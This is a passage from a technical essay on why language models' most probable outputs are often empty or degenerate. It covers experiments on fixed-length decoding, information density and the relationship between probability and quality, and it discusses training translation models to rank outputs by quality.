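*Making the Most of your Model* concedes that any higher probability is then an error in the model, but suggests that the model has generalized wrongly from other faults in the data. Europarl also contains translations that stop too early. In one pair, the German for "And the lyrics continue:" is translated into English as "And". In another, a heading about aid to Iran after an earthquake is reduced to the number "(1)". Few people who had seen such pairs would be more than 99.9% sure that a test set contains no empty translations.

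The model may likewise have learned that a translation can stop at any point, including before the first word. An experiment by Shi and colleagues supports this. Using a separate end token for each length made that generalization harder and almost eliminated empty outputs.

The bet is less convincing as a defense of the actual probabilities. A person might refuse it because there is no guarantee that the test set went through the same filter. Without label smoothing, Shi and colleagues' German-English model gave the empty output a probability of about 1 in 7,600. At that rate, five million filtered pairs would include about 650 empty translations, but they actually include none. The model's estimate is therefore far too high, even though random sampling would rarely produce an empty output.

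Filtering out empty texts leaves the truncated ones in place, so a perfect model of the remaining data could still have a one-word translation as its most probable output.

Noise does not plausibly explain one of Yoshida and colleagues' own results. They fine-tuned a medium-sized GPT-2 on five-sentence stories and had it write the last sentence. The stories are much cleaner than translation data, yet the model gave the empty output a higher probability than their translation model did. They accept that this is an estimation error and suspect that GPT-2 had retained some of what it learned earlier about where texts end.

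The table compares the models for which they found exact modes. The probabilities are geometric means over the inputs.

| Model | Inputs with an empty mode | Probability of the empty output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese-English translation | 57.7% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| GPT-2, story endings | 28.7% | about 1 in 2,200 |
| LLaMA-7B, no instruction tuning | 70.7% | 1 in 9,100 |
| Alpaca | 16% | 1 in 56,000 |
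| Guanaco | 7.7% | 1 in 400,000 |

Of the models compared, the story model gives the empty output the highest probability, yet the empty output is its most probable output less often than it is for LLaMA-7B. This is presumably because a single closing sentence has fewer good versions than a full answer, so each version gets a larger share of the probability.

Tuning on complete answers made the empty output less probable in Alpaca and Guanaco. Tuning can also improve the mode by reducing variety. *Making the Most of your Model* reports that in July 2023 GPT-4 wrote 20 sonnets about language processing, 18 of which began with "Upon". When a model uses fewer wordings, each one is more probable and can more easily outrank a bad output. A good mode does not prove that a model is good either, since a model that wrote the same correct sonnet every time would have an excellent mode.

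### Are there good outputs beneath the empty one?

If a few bad outputs are merely hiding the good ones, excluding the bad outputs should reveal the good ones. Yoshida and colleagues tested this by finding the most probable output at each of several fixed lengths, up to 12 tokens.

In one story, a girl named Sarah watches the night sky every evening through a telescope from her father. The most probable ending of any length was empty, with a probability of about 1 in 2,400. The most probable seven-token ending was "Sarah loved her new telescope.", exactly what the human author wrote, with a probability of about 1 in 5,400. In a random selection of 30 fixed-length endings, all were grammatical and relevant to their stories.

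These results also suggest that rarity does not fully explain bad modes. The telescope sentence is a good ending, although it is even less probable than the empty output.

Fixed-length translations were usually good too, if they were long enough to convey the meaning. One Chinese sentence describes a discussion of which chemicals to use when people went to treat a green pool, and translating it takes more than 12 tokens. In its most probable 12-token translation, the people turn the pool green instead of treating it.

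Excluding only the empty output is not enough. Stahlberg and Byrne's search with a minimum length still produced translations that were too short. Yoshida and colleagues write that emptiness appears to be the only fault in their translation model's modes, but one of their examples is an exception. For a Chinese sentence meaning that the year should be 2014 and not 2013, the mode is "Rather than 2013." The most probable eight-token translation, "It should be 2014 instead of 2013," is correct.

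Larger models have bad modes that a length rule cannot exclude. LLaMA-7B's mode often repeats the prompt, and Guanaco's is often a piece of it. For 46 of 1,000 prompts, Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output". Yoshida and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to estimate, from an unfinished answer, whether the complete one would be good. They added the logarithm of that estimate to the beam search score:

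$$\text{score} = \log P(y_1,\dots,y_t \mid x) + \log P(\text{good} \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_t)$$

On 248 instructions, human raters preferred the answers LLaMA-7B produced with the classifier in 55 percent of comparisons and those from ordinary beam search in 30.5 percent. The classifier was trained on scores from a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore selected for quality in general. The result shows that some answers are both probable and good, but not that LLaMA-7B would rank them first if the broken ones were removed.

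The fixed-length results are better evidence about the model's ranking, but they cover only texts too short for loops to gain much advantage.

### Do people avoid predictable text?

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1975 that speakers cooperate by following maxims, one of which is to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Holtzman and colleagues use this idea to explain why human text is less probable than beam search text. If people avoid stating the obvious, a decoder that always searches for the most predictable text will produce text that people wouldn't bother to write.

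People may tend to avoid saying the obvious, but a perfect model's probabilities would already reflect that habit, so a text that people avoid would have a low probability. If a model ranks such a text highest, that suggests an estimation error.

The uneven probabilities in human text also do not require an intention to inform. A series of coin flips contains improbable results too, and a coin has nothing to communicate. A more useful comparison is with random samples from the model, which miss the mode by chance. Holtzman and colleagues' perplexities for GPT-2 correspond to these averages of −log *P* per token, a standard measure of how much information a token carries:

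| Text | Information per token |
| --- | --- |
| Beam search | 0.4 |
| Human | 2.5 |
| Ancestral sampling | 3.1 |

Human text was less predictable than beam search output but more predictable than random samples from GPT-2. The table therefore gives no evidence that people deliberately write surprising text. The comparison is imperfect, though, because GPT-2's probabilities for unlikely words are unreliable, which makes its samples less predictable than they should be.

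Other researchers emphasize the uniform information density hypothesis, according to which speakers spread information evenly, avoiding both sudden bursts and stretches that carry little. In 2020, Meister and colleagues proposed that beam search works well in translation because it tends to produce such even text.

This seems to contradict Holtzman and colleagues, who found that human text varies more from token to token than beam search text. But a text can have an even rate of information that is too low, as in a loop, where every token carries almost none. Under the hypothesis, the ideal is a steady rate that listeners can follow, which for GPT-2 might be near the human average of 2.5. The two groups also studied different tasks. In translation, the source sentence fixes most of the content, so beam search output is less likely to become empty of information.

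Meister and colleagues' later method, locally typical sampling, does not help once a loop is established. The model gives the repeated token a high probability there, so that token is also the typical one.

Information measured this way is not always useful. A misspelled word and an important name can be equally improbable, and *Making the Most of your Model* points out that it is impossible to tell them apart from the probabilities alone.

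Whether predictable text is bad also depends on its purpose. *Making the Most of your Model* gives the hypothetical example of four-word sentences such as "Joe eats delicious toast." Each position has one common word with a probability of 10 percent and 90 rare words with a probability of 1 percent each. About 66 percent of the sentences contain no common word, but the most probable sentence contains only common words. Such a predictable sentence would be a sensible choice for a technical manual but a poor one for a novel.

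### Does higher probability mean better quality?

The mode is only the extreme end of a model's ranking, and probability can be a useful guide to quality among more ordinary outputs. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues had people rate texts from GPT-2 Large and found that quality rose with probability up to a point, then fell. They compared texts of the same length, so length bias cannot explain the reversal. Ott and colleagues found a similar pattern in translation when they measured quality with BLEU scores.

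The relationship between probability and quality also depends on the task. Wiher and colleagues found that more probable outputs tended to be better in translation and summarization but worse in stories. In 2023, Josifoski and colleagues found a mostly negative relationship in translation and a positive one in extracting facts from text. *Making the Most of your Model* suggests that the relationship can be positive in translation because ordinary decoding rules do not reach the extremely probable bad outputs.

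More recently, *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (Wu, Lei and Monz, 2025) compared expert translators' ratings with the average log-probability per token from Tower, a family of language models specialized in translation. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both put the translations in the same order, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated.

For English to German, training on more good translations raised the correlation only from about 0.515 to 0.54. Increasing the model size from 7 to 13 billion parameters generally improved the translations but barely changed the correlation. Some of the correlation may reflect the difficulty of the source sentences, since translations of hard sentences are likely to be both less probable and worse.

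Wu and colleagues then trained the models directly to rank translations by quality. For each of about 2,000 English sentences per target language, they collected 16 translations from GPT-4o-mini and scored them with an automatic quality measure. The loss is the negative correlation between log-probability *z* and quality *q*:

$$L = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{z_i-\mu_z}{\sigma_z}\cdot\frac{q_i-\mu_q}{\sigma_q}$$

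Here *k* is the number of translations, μ is an average and σ a standard deviation. In this invented example, the worst of three translations is at first the most probable:

| Translation | Quality | Log-probability before | Log-probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.7 | −10 | −12 |
| B | 0.9 | −12 | −10 |
| C | 0.8 | −14 | −11 |
| Correlation with quality | – | −0.5 | 1 |

The correlation stays the same if all the log-probabilities fall by an equal amount, so a second loss term keeps the best translation probable.

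After this training, the 13-billion-parameter model's probabilities matched the expert ratings better than scores from CometKiwi, an automatic quality metric trained on human ratings. Beam search also improved. With a beam size of 5, beam search on an ordinary Tower model had done worse than using a quality measure to choose the best of 10 random samples. After the new training, it did about as well as choosing the best of 100.

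In 200 comparisons of English-Chinese translations, human raters scored the new model higher in 106 and lower in 32. This suggests that the improvement did not come only from quirks in the quality measure used in training.

The experiment supports the objection to the first step of the argument. Likelihood training had already produced good translation models, but their ranking of translations by quality improved greatly only when they were trained with a loss that targeted ranking. The experiment does not show whether the most probable outputs improved, because Wu and colleagues trained on plausible translations and searched with a narrow beam. The most probable output could still have been empty.

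In 2026 experiments, both Hirak and colleagues and *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* found that more probable outputs were not reliably better, even within narrow beams.
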